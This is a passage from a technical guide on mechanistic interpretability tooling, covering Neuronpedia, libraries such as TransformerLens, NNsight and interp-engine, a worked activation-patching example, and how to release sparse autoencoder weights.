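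Lin calls these results strong evidence, though not proof. The pattern of errors is more persuasive than their occurrence, since almost any large disturbance can spoil an answer. "Albany" is the capital of the wrong state, which is what one would expect if only the Texas step had failed. A sceptical reader could also suppress an unrelated group of features equally hard and check that the model still says "Austin". People who don't program can now do a form of causal testing that used to require code.

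The reader can share the result by copying the link. Neuronpedia stores search and steering results, so the recipient doesn't have to wait ten seconds or more for the model to run. Other users can't see those results without the link, but a lawyer testing the legal-text feature should probably still use a published contract rather than a client's.

A team that has computed attribution graphs with its own software, or for a model that Neuronpedia does not run, can upload them in the site's file format for users to explore like the site's own graphs. Researchers at Goodfire and at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, have done this. Authors can also embed feature pages in their own articles. For a claim like the legal-text one, a web page with three or four embedded features would give readers most of what a custom interactive figure offers and also let them type in a sentence. It would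 take perhaps a day to build.

### How large Neuronpedia is, and who keeps it running

Neuronpedia started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and for a while it was a game in which players competed to explain them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game to focus on researchers. When Lin released the code in March 2025, the public data covered 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar units, and took up over four terabytes.

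Neuronpedia has grown quickly since. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced pages for more than 64 million SAE features and transcoder units from ten versions of Google's Gemma 3 alone, although some pages and labels were not ready. In July, the site was offering downloads for using the Jacobian lens with 36 models. The lens is a newer method of listing the concepts active inside a model partway through a computation. By the autumn the site listed about 40 models, and in November its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced the addition of 8.6 million individual neurons.

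A small group maintains all this. In early 2024 Lin was working alone, more than 70 hours a week, and doing all the coding, design, bug fixing and fundraising. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a funding page from that period, lists $250,000 a year as close to the minimum for keeping the site running, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. The earlier grants had run out, and Lin was paying the bills personally.

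That request is out of date, and the site has since gained larger backers, including Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. It still depends on a few people, so losing one can matter a great deal. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, had three people when it applied for money to generate 40 million feature pages. In a later comment on Manifund, a funder regretted that the main person with a research background had left, and welcomed the arrival of David Chanin, who now also develops the group's library for training SAEs.

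Because Neuronpedia's code is open, another group could run its own copy and load the exported data if the site closed. But that group would need servers and someone willing to maintain a large, frequently changing program. A team whose paper relies on links to the site should keep its own copies of whatever those links show.

### Where a hosted tool stops being enough

Neuronpedia runs only models with public weights, so it can't run Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it may lack some functions even for the models it supports. When Qwen3-4B became the second model with graph generation, in August 2025, users could not steer it from the graph, and prompts were limited to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, which is shorter than many contract clauses. The limits have since loosened, so the current ones are worth checking before planning a study.

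Rate limits make hosted tools impractical for most large experiments. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, which is plenty for someone exploring by hand, but steering a model on 10,000 prompts would take almost 42 hours. Lin's team has given some researchers a higher limit for free when they asked by email. A notebook is better for most work on that scale.

A subtler problem is that the labels are often wrong, as Lin admits. People have examined very few of these millions of features, and a language model writes most of the labels after looking at a handful of examples. One label described a feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, but the tokens the feature promoted were all names of cities. Another feature was labelled "citation numbers", but in every example the token after the one that activated it most was "8", so the feature apparently makes the model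 write an 8.

Lin devised a labelling method that handled both cases, calling the first "cities" and the second "say 8". The method gives the labelling model the tokens that the feature promotes and the tokens that come next in the text, and prompts it for short answers. Lin expects the method to do worse on subtle patterns that span longer passages, but had found no example by the time of the post. "Legal text" is roughly that kind of pattern, since a clause's structure may make it legal as much as any single word does.

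Without a measured error rate, readers can't tell how far to trust a label they have not tested. They might also search the labels for "legal", find nothing and conclude that the model has no such feature, when the labelling model may have described it as "formal writing".

Finally, a feature page can show a reader that feature 5,943 responds to certain passages, but not why this matters, which rival explanations researchers have ruled out, or how the feature bears on a larger claim about the model. Neuronpedia also hosts some writing that includes such arguments, but researchers have to write it themselves. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, used the site to publish *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, which combines replications of the work on attribution graphs with their views on where the method fits.

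### Interfaces written by AI

The choice between a custom interface and a hosted one used to depend largely on whether the team could afford a programmer. Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that building an interpretability tool or starting a research project is now "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt".

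This is believable as a statement about programming. Over a year earlier, Lin had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single prompt and got back Steerify, a working steering app that needed no corrections. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so a researcher who wants a slider that moves through a feature's examples can probably have one within an hour.

Steerify was cheap partly because the expensive components already existed. The agent built it from Neuronpedia's own parts, after Lin's team had paused most other development for two months to clean up and document the code. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a separate site that lets visitors swap one concept for another inside a model, also uses existing work: Anthropic's code and files that Neuronpedia had prepared for each model. Making each file takes a long GPU job, for which Neuronpedia used 1,000 prompts. A few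 dollars can pay for an interface to shared code and files like these, but usually can't pay for producing them.

The same April post illustrates what a prompt may leave undone. Neuronpedia had worked with OpenAI on a viewer for an experimental model trained only on Python code. The site's usual labelling method produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which apply to all of the model's input. The usual sample texts produced examples that made no sense, because their comments and names contained words that were not in the model's training data. The model's negative activations were also meaningful. One neuron was strongly positive on the Python keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted", so a page showing only positive activations would have hidden half of what the neuron did.

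The team wrote a new labelling method, simplified the sample code and designed a page that shows both sides. None of the original problems would have triggered an error message. A viewer with all three would have loaded quickly and looked professional, but researchers would have learned almost nothing from it. An agent could have made each repair on request, and a good one might have noticed the useless labels unprompted, but someone had to know what a useful page would look like. Even after the repairs, Lin and colleagues warned users that nobody had fully validated the work and urged caution in using it for research.

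Checking is still a substantial job when AI writes the code. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), which announces the software that now runs Neuronpedia's models, says that the team built it with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance". To validate it, the team compared its outputs with those of other interpretability software on more than 50 models, and found that some of the other programs produced incorrect outputs. Researchers had presumably been using those programs without noticing, since a wrong activation looks like any other number and a better-looking chart does not make it easier to spot.

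AI can do some of the checking too. Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from the ARENA course, built a framework in which a coding agent replicates a published paper on a different model and submits the results for review. Goldfine used it to produce a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts. Neuronpedia's team likes the idea but wants to see how the agents' replications compare with those by people, with or without AI assistance. Until someone makes that comparison, an agent's successful replication is useful evidence but still needs checking.

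AI mostly helps a team choose what to show by making it faster to try options. A team can now build five versions of a figure in an afternoon, but it still has to watch readers use them to decide which one to keep, as the *Transformer Explainer* team did before adding its guide. Distill's editors spent their 50 hours on problems like this, and a team that spends no time on them will probably produce an interactive article that works but that few readers understand.

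How much maintenance an interface needs depends on what it does. A figure made of stored images needs no model and almost no attention, and any web host can serve it for years. A live tool needs a machine to run the model, software updates, and somebody to notice when it breaks. Quickly made tools are particularly likely to lack that person. Lin and colleagues also complained that nobody could easily find or organise such tools, and launched a public directory to help.

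A map librarian whom Conlen and Heer interviewed regularly meets students who have spent a semester on an elaborate interactive project and then discover that it is hard to preserve. The librarian suggested recording a video of the project in use and adding a transcript that explains the choices behind it. A team building an interpretability interface could also save the inputs and outputs behind every figure as an ordinary data file, so the evidence remains available if the tool disappears.

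## Choosing a library that opens up the model

A reader who wants to run an analysis that no interface offers needs software that lets their own code access the model's activations. Most open models are available from Hugging Face, a company that hosts weights and maintains Transformers, the Python library most people use to load and run them. In ordinary use, Transformers returns only the model's output. Interpretability libraries add convenient access to the intermediate activations.

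### Hook points, caches and overwriting

A forward pass is one run of an input through the whole network. In a language model, it starts with the tokens and ends with a logit, or score, for every token that could come next. The model is more likely to choose a token with a higher logit. During the pass, the computer produces a huge number of activations and discards most of them once the next layer has used them.

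An interpretability library names the places in a model where a user may want to read or change activations, such as the residual stream after layer 6 or the output of an attention module. A hook attached to one of these places, or hook points, can copy the activation or overwrite it. Researchers call a collection of copies a cache. TransformerLens, which Nanda wrote after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, can cache the activations of GPT-2 Small in about three lines of code on a computer without a GPU.

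None of this requires a special library, because PyTorch, the framework underneath most open models, has its own hooks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which setting three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value makes the model answer "lie" instead of "truth". This takes six lines with PyTorch's hooks and three with the paper's library, NNsight. The difference matters more in a real experiment, which may cover every layer of several models. A PyTorch hook also stays attached until the user removes it, so a forgotten hook in one notebook cell can alter every later result.

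### A worked example of activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention that copies an activation from one run of a model into another. It helps locate the information in the model that an answer depends on.

Take a 12-layer model and two prompts that differ by one token. The clean prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The corrupted prompt has Oakland, a city in California, in place of Dallas. The model should answer "Austin" to the clean prompt and "Sacramento" to the corrupted one. The logit difference measures how strongly it favours Austin:

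$$d = \text{logit}(\text{Austin}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sacramento}).$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the clean run gives Austin a logit of 14 and Sacramento 10, so $d_{\text{clean}} = 4$. The corrupted run gives them 9 and 11, so $d_{\text{corrupted}} = -2$. The researcher saves the residual stream at the last token, "is", after layer 9 of the clean run. Then they run the corrupted prompt again and overwrite the same activation with the saved one. If the logit difference is now 2.5, the patch scores

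$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.75.$$

With NNsight, the library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the code for a GPT-2 model would look like this:

```python
with model.trace("Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is"):
    saved = model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace("Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is"):
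    model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1] = saved
    patched_logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Layer 9 appears as `h[8]` because Python counts from zero, which makes it easy to patch the wrong layer.

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Here, patching one vector moved the logit difference three quarters of the way back to its clean value, which favours Austin. Scores can rise above 1, or fall below 0 if a patch pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

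Researchers usually patch many places and compare the scores, as in this table of invented results:

| Activation copied from the clean run | Patched logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| City name, after layer 2 | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| "is", after layer 2 | −1.9 | 0.02 |
| "is", after layer 9 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| "capital", after layer 2 | −2.0 | 0 |

After layer 2, nearly all the information that separates the two prompts is still at the city's position. By layer 9, most of it has reached the last token. Attention must have carried it there, because an MLP works on each position separately.

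The "capital" row is a test of the code. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a token before the city has the same activations in both runs, and copying them from one run to the other should change nothing. If the score in that row differs from 0 by more than rounding error, the code has a bug.

Two of the scores add up to 1.7 because the same information passes through both places on its way to the output, so the scores can't be read as shares of a total. The 0.75 also doesn't show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The copied vector could contain "Dallas", "Texas" or "Austin", and any of these would help to restore the answer. To tell them apart, the researcher could patch something smaller, such as a single feature, or use prompts that ask a different question about the state.

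The method also requires a model that can produce the correct answer. If the clean and corrupted logit differences were only 0.1 apart, an error of 0.05 in the patched run would shift the score by half.

### TransformerLens and the move from rewriting models to wrapping them

Every company that releases models arranges and names their parts slightly differently. TransformerLens 1 and 2 dealt with this by loading the weights of GPT-2, Llama and others into the library's own general transformer. The hook points then had the same names in every model, so code that patched GPT-2 needed little more than a new model name to patch Llama.

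The drawback was that someone had to fit each new architecture into the common form, and the result could differ from the original. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reported that missing models were among users' most common complaints, and that contributors struggled to make the library's logits match Hugging Face's. At the time, the library supported roughly two dozen model families.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, runs Hugging Face's own implementation of a model inside an adapter. The adapter maps each standard component to its counterpart in that implementation and adds hook points with uniform names. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, so each adapter serves nearly 190 models on average. Somebody still has to write an adapter for each new architecture, but this is much less work than rewriting the model. Larson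 was also working on a tool that would have Claude draft the adapter.

With the new loading function in TransformerLens 3.0, the numbers inside the model match Hugging Face's by default. This is usually what people want, but it can be wrong for some analyses. Direct logit attribution, a common technique, relies on the residual stream being a sum. A researcher can take the term that one module added and calculate how far it raised the logit for "Austin". However, most models have a normalisation step between the residual stream and the logits that multiplies each number by a learned weight. Versions 1 and 2 merged these weights into the next calculation when they loaded a model, so a short formula that ignored them still gave the right answer. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the raw weights give wrong attributions, and the user has to switch the old processing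 on. Notebooks that keep the old loading function still get the processed weights under 3.0, but a notebook moved to the new one can produce different numbers.

This is still the easiest library for a newcomer. ARENA's interpretability course uses it and has exercises with solutions for most standard techniques. It installs with one command, and a small model runs on a laptop or in Colab. With this or any of the other libraries, the user needs a Hugging Face access token to download models whose makers restrict access, such as Llama and Gemma.

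Larger models need a GPU with enough memory. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ bytes for its weights alone. GPT-2 Small needs about a quarter of a gigabyte, and Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 gigabytes. At release, version 3.0 lacked the old option for splitting a model across several GPUs.

Support for unusual model designs is uneven. TransformerLens has only experimental support for Mamba, a family of language models that don't use ordinary attention. Some DeepSeek models compress part of their attention calculation, so they lack hook points for the separate inputs to that calculation. In OLMo 2, certain hook names refer to a different point in the layer than they do in other models, so someone comparing models can run the same line of code on both without getting equivalent results.

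### NNsight and experiments on borrowed machines

NNsight leaves the model as it is and works with any PyTorch network, including image models and networks the user has designed. As the example above shows, the user writes ordinary Python inside a block as if the activations already existed, and the code describes what should happen once the model runs. The 2024 version recorded the block as a graph of operations, which users could save as a text file, and ran the graph after the block ended. Current versions run the user's instructions alongside the forward pass, so the user has to write them in the order the model reaches each point.

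Because the experiment is separate from the model, the two can also be on different computers. If the user adds `remote=True`, NNsight sends the instructions to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service run by Northeastern University with a computing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF keeps large models loaded, runs the experiment and sends back only what the user asked to save. Access is free for researchers who register for a key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*.

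Llama-3.1-405B is the largest model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists. Its weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than ten high-end GPUs of 80 gigabytes each can hold. Through NDIF, someone can patch the model from a laptop.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service partly because researchers had been studying much weaker models than the best open ones. The team examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. More capable models were already available, so the team suspects that engineering and hardware were part of the obstacle. Some researchers may have preferred small models because they are easier to understand.

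In tests, sending patching experiments to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, but it was faster than using a high-performance computing node for models of three billion parameters or more. NDIF also patched much faster than Petals, an older service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Petals has to send large activations to the user for editing and then get them back, whereas NDIF receives a few lines of instructions.

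NNsight is somewhat harder for newcomers than TransformerLens because they have to learn each model's internal names. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, but Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. Mistakes inside a block can also be hard to trace. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a small add-on that standardizes the names across models and was tested on more than 50 model variants.

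NDIF works only with models that the service can run and that the user has permission to download. A notebook that depends on NDIF will also stop working if the service does. It makes sense to use a small model that readers can run themselves for most of the notebook, and to use NDIF only for one section that tests whether the finding holds in a large model.

### interp-engine and fast inference

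Chatbot companies run models on inference engines such as vLLM, an open program designed to answer many requests at once, because ordinary Transformers code is too slow. Researchers need similar speed to collect activations from millions of sentences or to run a website that responds to visitors.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why the methods that make these engines fast also make activations harder to collect. To keep the GPUs busy, an engine joins tokens from unrelated prompts into one long list, and may split a long prompt across several forward passes. It also divides a large model among several GPUs, so a hook in the wrong place can pick up only part of an activation. The software therefore has to track which activations belong to which token of which prompt.

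Goodfire needed an engine of this kind to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. It collected activations for three billion tokens from a single layer, about 33 terabytes of data. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten such machines could finish in six hours. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as a speed for simple code, the job would have taken about a year.

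Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released in August 2026, saves researchers most of this work. It builds on vLLM and offers 34 standard hook points, with the same names for every architecture. Lin reports that it has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on that model, it finished a single response about seven times faster. The throughput figure is probably more relevant to bulk jobs, and the single-response figure to someone waiting for an answer.

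A newcomer can look up each hook point on a diagram of the model and copy the code for it. Another page calculates which GPU the chosen model and hook points need. The user still has to rent or own a suitable GPU and run a more complicated program than a small notebook requires. Neuronpedia's team had checked over 50 models by release, far fewer than TransformerLens can load, so an obscure model may not be on the list.

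*vLLM-Lens*, another extension to vLLM, comes from a UK government code repository and can spread a model over several machines. Its developers ran three lie-detection tests on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. It reads and changes only the residual stream, so patching a single attention module would take extra programming.

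How much speed matters depends on the task. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 prompts with four libraries. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four took about a third of a second, although TransformerLens needed 21 seconds to load the model and the others needed 6 or less. *vLLM-Lens* reports a different test, in which a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 responses while the tool recorded one layer. The tool was 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens and 8.1 times as fast as Transformers with hooks. Its developers had tuned it on the same computers they used for the test, and a forthcoming version of NNsight was equally fast on one GPU. Still, a large speedup on this task makes sense because vLLM was designed for writing long responses, whereas somebody patching 32 short prompts would gain almost nothing by switching.

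None of these libraries can open up a closed model. NNsight could technically run on a company's own servers without revealing the weights, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to offer this. Anthropic has had an internal tool for inspecting its models since at least 2021, and the tool's design inspired TransformerLens.

### Checking that the activations are right

A library can start to return wrong numbers when the software underneath it changes. Dumas describes a case from 2025, when version 4.54 of Transformers changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return. Before the change, a layer returned its activations inside a Python tuple, and researchers wrote `[0]` to take them out. Afterwards, the layer returned the activations directly, so `[0]` selected the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability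 experiments.

nnterp caught this on the first day because it tests every model as it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shape and that an intervention changes the output. It also checks that attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, add up to 1. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs.

Most developers also run the same prompts through their library and through Transformers, then compare the results. Since version 3.0, TransformerLens has done this for every adapter and published a list of the models that have passed. The main test suite doesn't cover Mamba models, which have separate tests.

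Lin's team also checked interp-engine against Transformers and helped fix the errors it found in other engines. The announcement doesn't name the engines or say how large the errors were, so researchers can't tell from it whether their past results are affected. But the team has published the comparison scripts and plans to repeat the tests periodically.

These comparisons are most informative when the programs share little code. TransformerLens 3, NNsight and nnterp can all run the same Transformers model, so an error in that model's code would appear in all three and their results would still agree. vLLM has its own versions of most models, so if interp-engine gives the same activations as NNsight, a shared mistake is much less likely.

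The numbers rarely match to the last digit, because computers round differently depending on the order of calculations. This matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. If two sub-networks have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute error in the logits of Mixtral, a model of this type, running at 16-bit precision. An error of that size would be negligible in the Dallas example, where the clean and corrupted runs were 6 apart, but it could matter in a study of a component whose whole effect is 0.01.

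Matching logits also don't prove that each hook point reads what its name suggests. A library could run OLMo 2 perfectly and still mislead a user who doesn't know that some of its hooks read from a different place in the model. The TransformerLens documentation warns developers about a similar problem in Gemma, where an unnecessary conversion in the adapter would scale the recorded embeddings (the vectors that tokens start with) twice.

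A notebook inherits any such error from its library. Suppose a hook labelled "after layer 9" actually reads layer 10. A published score of 0.75 for layer 9 is then really the score for layer 10. Everyone who re-runs the notebook still gets 0.75, and readers who try other cities get consistent results, because every run reads layer 10.

The patching score can also look plausible when the logits are wrong. If a library made every logit 10% too large, the error would cancel out of the fraction, and the score would still be 0.75. This makes the score fairly robust, but a plausible score is therefore poor evidence that the library works.

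Authors can run a few quick checks before they publish. They can compare the library's logits with those from Transformers on their own prompts, copy an activation from the clean run into a second clean run, which should change nothing, and patch a token that comes before the city. These checks wouldn't expose the mislabelled layer, but repeating the main result with an independent library probably would. A coding agent can quickly translate a short notebook from NNsight to interp-engine, but somebody should check that it chose equivalent hook points.

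### Which library to use for which task

| Task | Library to start with | Hardware | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the standard techniques, or study a small model closely | TransformerLens | A laptop or Colab | Some analyses need the processed weights |
| Repeat an experiment on several open models | TransformerLens or nnterp | A GPU large enough for the biggest model | Some hook points are missing or in a different place |
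| Study an image model or a custom network | NNsight | Depends on the network | The user has to find the internal names |
| Study a model too large for the reader's computer | NNsight with NDIF | A laptop and a free key | Limited choice of models, and reliance on a service |
| Collect activations in bulk, or run a live website | interp-engine | One or more rented GPUs | More setup, and fewer checked models |
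| Read the residual stream of a trillion-parameter model | vLLM-Lens | A cluster of GPUs | Few other hook points |

Some tasks call for a specialised library on top of these, such as SAELens for sparse autoencoders or circuit-tracer for attribution graphs.

Authors should also consider what their readers already know. A team might study the legal-text feature with interp-engine because it needs activations from five million contracts. It could still publish the notebook in TransformerLens with a hundred contracts, so that more readers can run and change it, and provide the full results as a file. Comparing the two versions could also reveal errors, since the hundred contracts should give nearly the same activations in both.

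## Releasing sparse autoencoder and transcoder weights

Suppose a notebook claims that feature 5,943 in a team's SAE responds to legal text. A reader who can record the model's activations still needs that SAE to re-run the notebook. If the team publishes its training code but not the trained weights, the reader can train another SAE, but unless every detail of the training matches, its feature 5,943 will probably respond to something else. The new SAE may have a legal-text feature at a different index, or may not have one.

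Training one small SAE takes little compute. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a related kind of autoencoder, with 8,192 features, that takes about 15 minutes to train on a consumer graphics card for a model of 0.8 billion parameters. Researchers need much more compute if they want an SAE for every layer of a larger model, so that they can follow a computation through the network. Google DeepMind trained such a set for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, on a scale that hardly any reader of a notebook could repeat. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the work used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, and that the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 22 million gigabytes.

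### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and describes it with a list of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. It first encodes the activation and then decodes the result:

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The two $W$s are large tables of trained numbers, and the two $b$s are trained vectors called biases. Encoding gives each feature a score for how well the activation matches it, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of those scores to zero. The remaining scores are the feature activations Neuronpedia displays. Decoding multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its activation and adds up the results. If training went well, $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.

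Early SAEs used ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero. TopK keeps only the $k$ highest scores. Both Gemma Scope releases use JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs. It gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

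If the legal-text feature has a threshold of 2, a token that scores 1.9 gets 0 and a token that scores 2.1 keeps its 2.1. Weak matches disappear, and strong ones keep their full strength. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the second term is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$. A higher penalty produces shorter descriptions that are usually less accurate.

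A transcoder uses the same two steps to predict an MLP's output from its input $x$. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained transcoders with a skip connection, an extra term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ that handles the linear part of what the MLP does. These were more accurate than transcoders without the skip connection at the same sparsity.

### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

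The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. To measure accuracy, researchers often run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and see how much worse it gets at predicting text. If $L$ is the model's prediction loss, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

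where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when the researchers replace the activation with zeros or an average. A perfect SAE scores 1.

The score depends heavily on how much removing the activations raises the loss. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 and the SAE raises it to 2.6. If removing the residual stream raises the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 99%. If removing a single MLP's output raises it only to 2.9, an SAE that also raises the loss to 2.6 recovers 75%. Google DeepMind's papers avoid this problem by reporting the increase in loss from the SAE, which is 0.1 in both cases.

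They also report the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE with an FVU of 0 is perfect, and one with an FVU of 1 does no better than guessing the average every time. This needs only the recorded activations, so it is the quickest check for someone who has just downloaded an SAE.

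Users can't tell from any of these measures whether the features mean anything. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable metric for SAE quality.

### How large the files are

Take the smallest SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers. The stream has $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions and each SAE has $M = 16{,}384$ features. The encoder and decoder each contain $M \times n$ numbers, so together they have

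$$2 \times 16{,}384 \times 2{,}304 = 75{,}497{,}472$$

parameters. The biases and thresholds add only about 35,000. At 32 bits, or four bytes, per parameter, one SAE takes up 0.3 gigabytes, and one for each of the 26 layers comes to 7.9 gigabytes. The model itself has 2.6 billion parameters and needs about 5.2 gigabytes at 16 bits, so even this minimal set is larger than the model it describes.

File size grows in proportion to the number of features. A set with 65,536 features per layer would need over 31 gigabytes, and a single SAE with about a million features needs 19 gigabytes. Users can halve these sizes by converting the weights to 16 bits, which made a negligible difference to quality in the tests in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

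Lieberum and colleagues trained each small SAE on 4 billion tokens. The activations for that many tokens at one layer would fill about 37 terabytes, which almost nobody could download, but a team can easily share the 0.3-gigabyte SAE trained on them.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

The original Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different sparsity levels. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. Each fully covered layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

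Most of these SAEs are for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat. They also work fairly well on chat models. When the researchers ran SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on replies by the chat version, the loss rose almost as little as it did with SAEs trained on the chat version.

In December 2025, the team released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five sizes, in both base and chat versions. The two smallest sizes also have cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project required about 110 petabytes of storage, nearly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters.

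A trillion parameters would take up four terabytes at 32 bits, so users have to choose which weights to use. For studying a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active on each token. For attribution graphs, it recommends transcoders, perhaps with only 16,000 features because computing the graphs can take a great deal of compute.

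The team released the weights together with a Colab tutorial and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. All three use SAEs from the same release, so people can take a finding from one format and study it in another. If a lawyer trying the demonstration notices a feature that activates on leases but not on other contracts, a researcher can load the same SAE, look up the feature by its number and test it on ten thousand documents. Adding a tutorial and a demonstration costs a team very little compared with training the SAEs.

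### What a usable release contains

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody can re-run the analysis |
| Exact hook point | The user feeds in activations from the wrong place |
| Input scaling | Far too many or too few features activate |
| Training text, and any tokens left out | The user tests the SAE on text for which it was never suitable |
| Expected L0 and FVU on a named text | The user can't tell whether the SAE has loaded correctly |
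| Example texts for each feature | The features are only numbers until the user collects examples |
| Licence | Companies and cautious universities may not use the weights |
| Working code that loads one SAE | Each user has to work out the file format |

A release has to specify the hook point precisely, because "layer 12 attention" could mean several things. The Gemma Scope attention SAEs, for example, use the combined output of the attention heads before the module's final linear projection. Both Gemma Scope releases have a licence that lets anyone reuse the weights if they give credit, but the Gemma 2 models have a separate licence.

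Users also need to know about the training text, even if the team can't share it. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several types of text, the SAEs did worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mainly English. A lawyer who tried the feature on French contracts might blame it for a weakness of the whole SAE.

Example texts are usually the largest item after the weights. Neuronpedia can host them and offers downloads of the top examples and labels, so users don't have to request features one at a time.

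Even a careful release can have mistakes in its instructions. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the download page for the SAEs of the 4-billion-parameter chat model, explains the folders, gives advice on choosing an SAE, and mentions that each SAE has a file with its exact L0. But its sample code tries to load layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues' paper, has only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The page also describes that folder's contents as SAEs for the 270-million-parameter base model. These mistakes look like remnants of a template, and an expert would sort them out in minutes, but a student might not. Having somebody follow the page on a new computer could have caught both.

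### Loading an SAE and noticing mistakes

Most people load released SAEs with SAELens, an open library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. It has one loading function for many releases, and contributors can write converters for SAEs from other software:

```python
import sae_lens

collection = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
which_one = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
legal_sae = sae_lens.SAE.from_pretrained(collection, which_one)

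print(legal_sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name)
features = legal_sae.encode(activations)
```

The `print` line shows the hook point, which SAELens stores with the weights. The activations can come from TransformerLens, NNsight or plain PyTorch, but hook point names differ between libraries. The NNsight example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* takes `output[0]` from a layer, the same indexing that caused the silent bugs Dumas reported.

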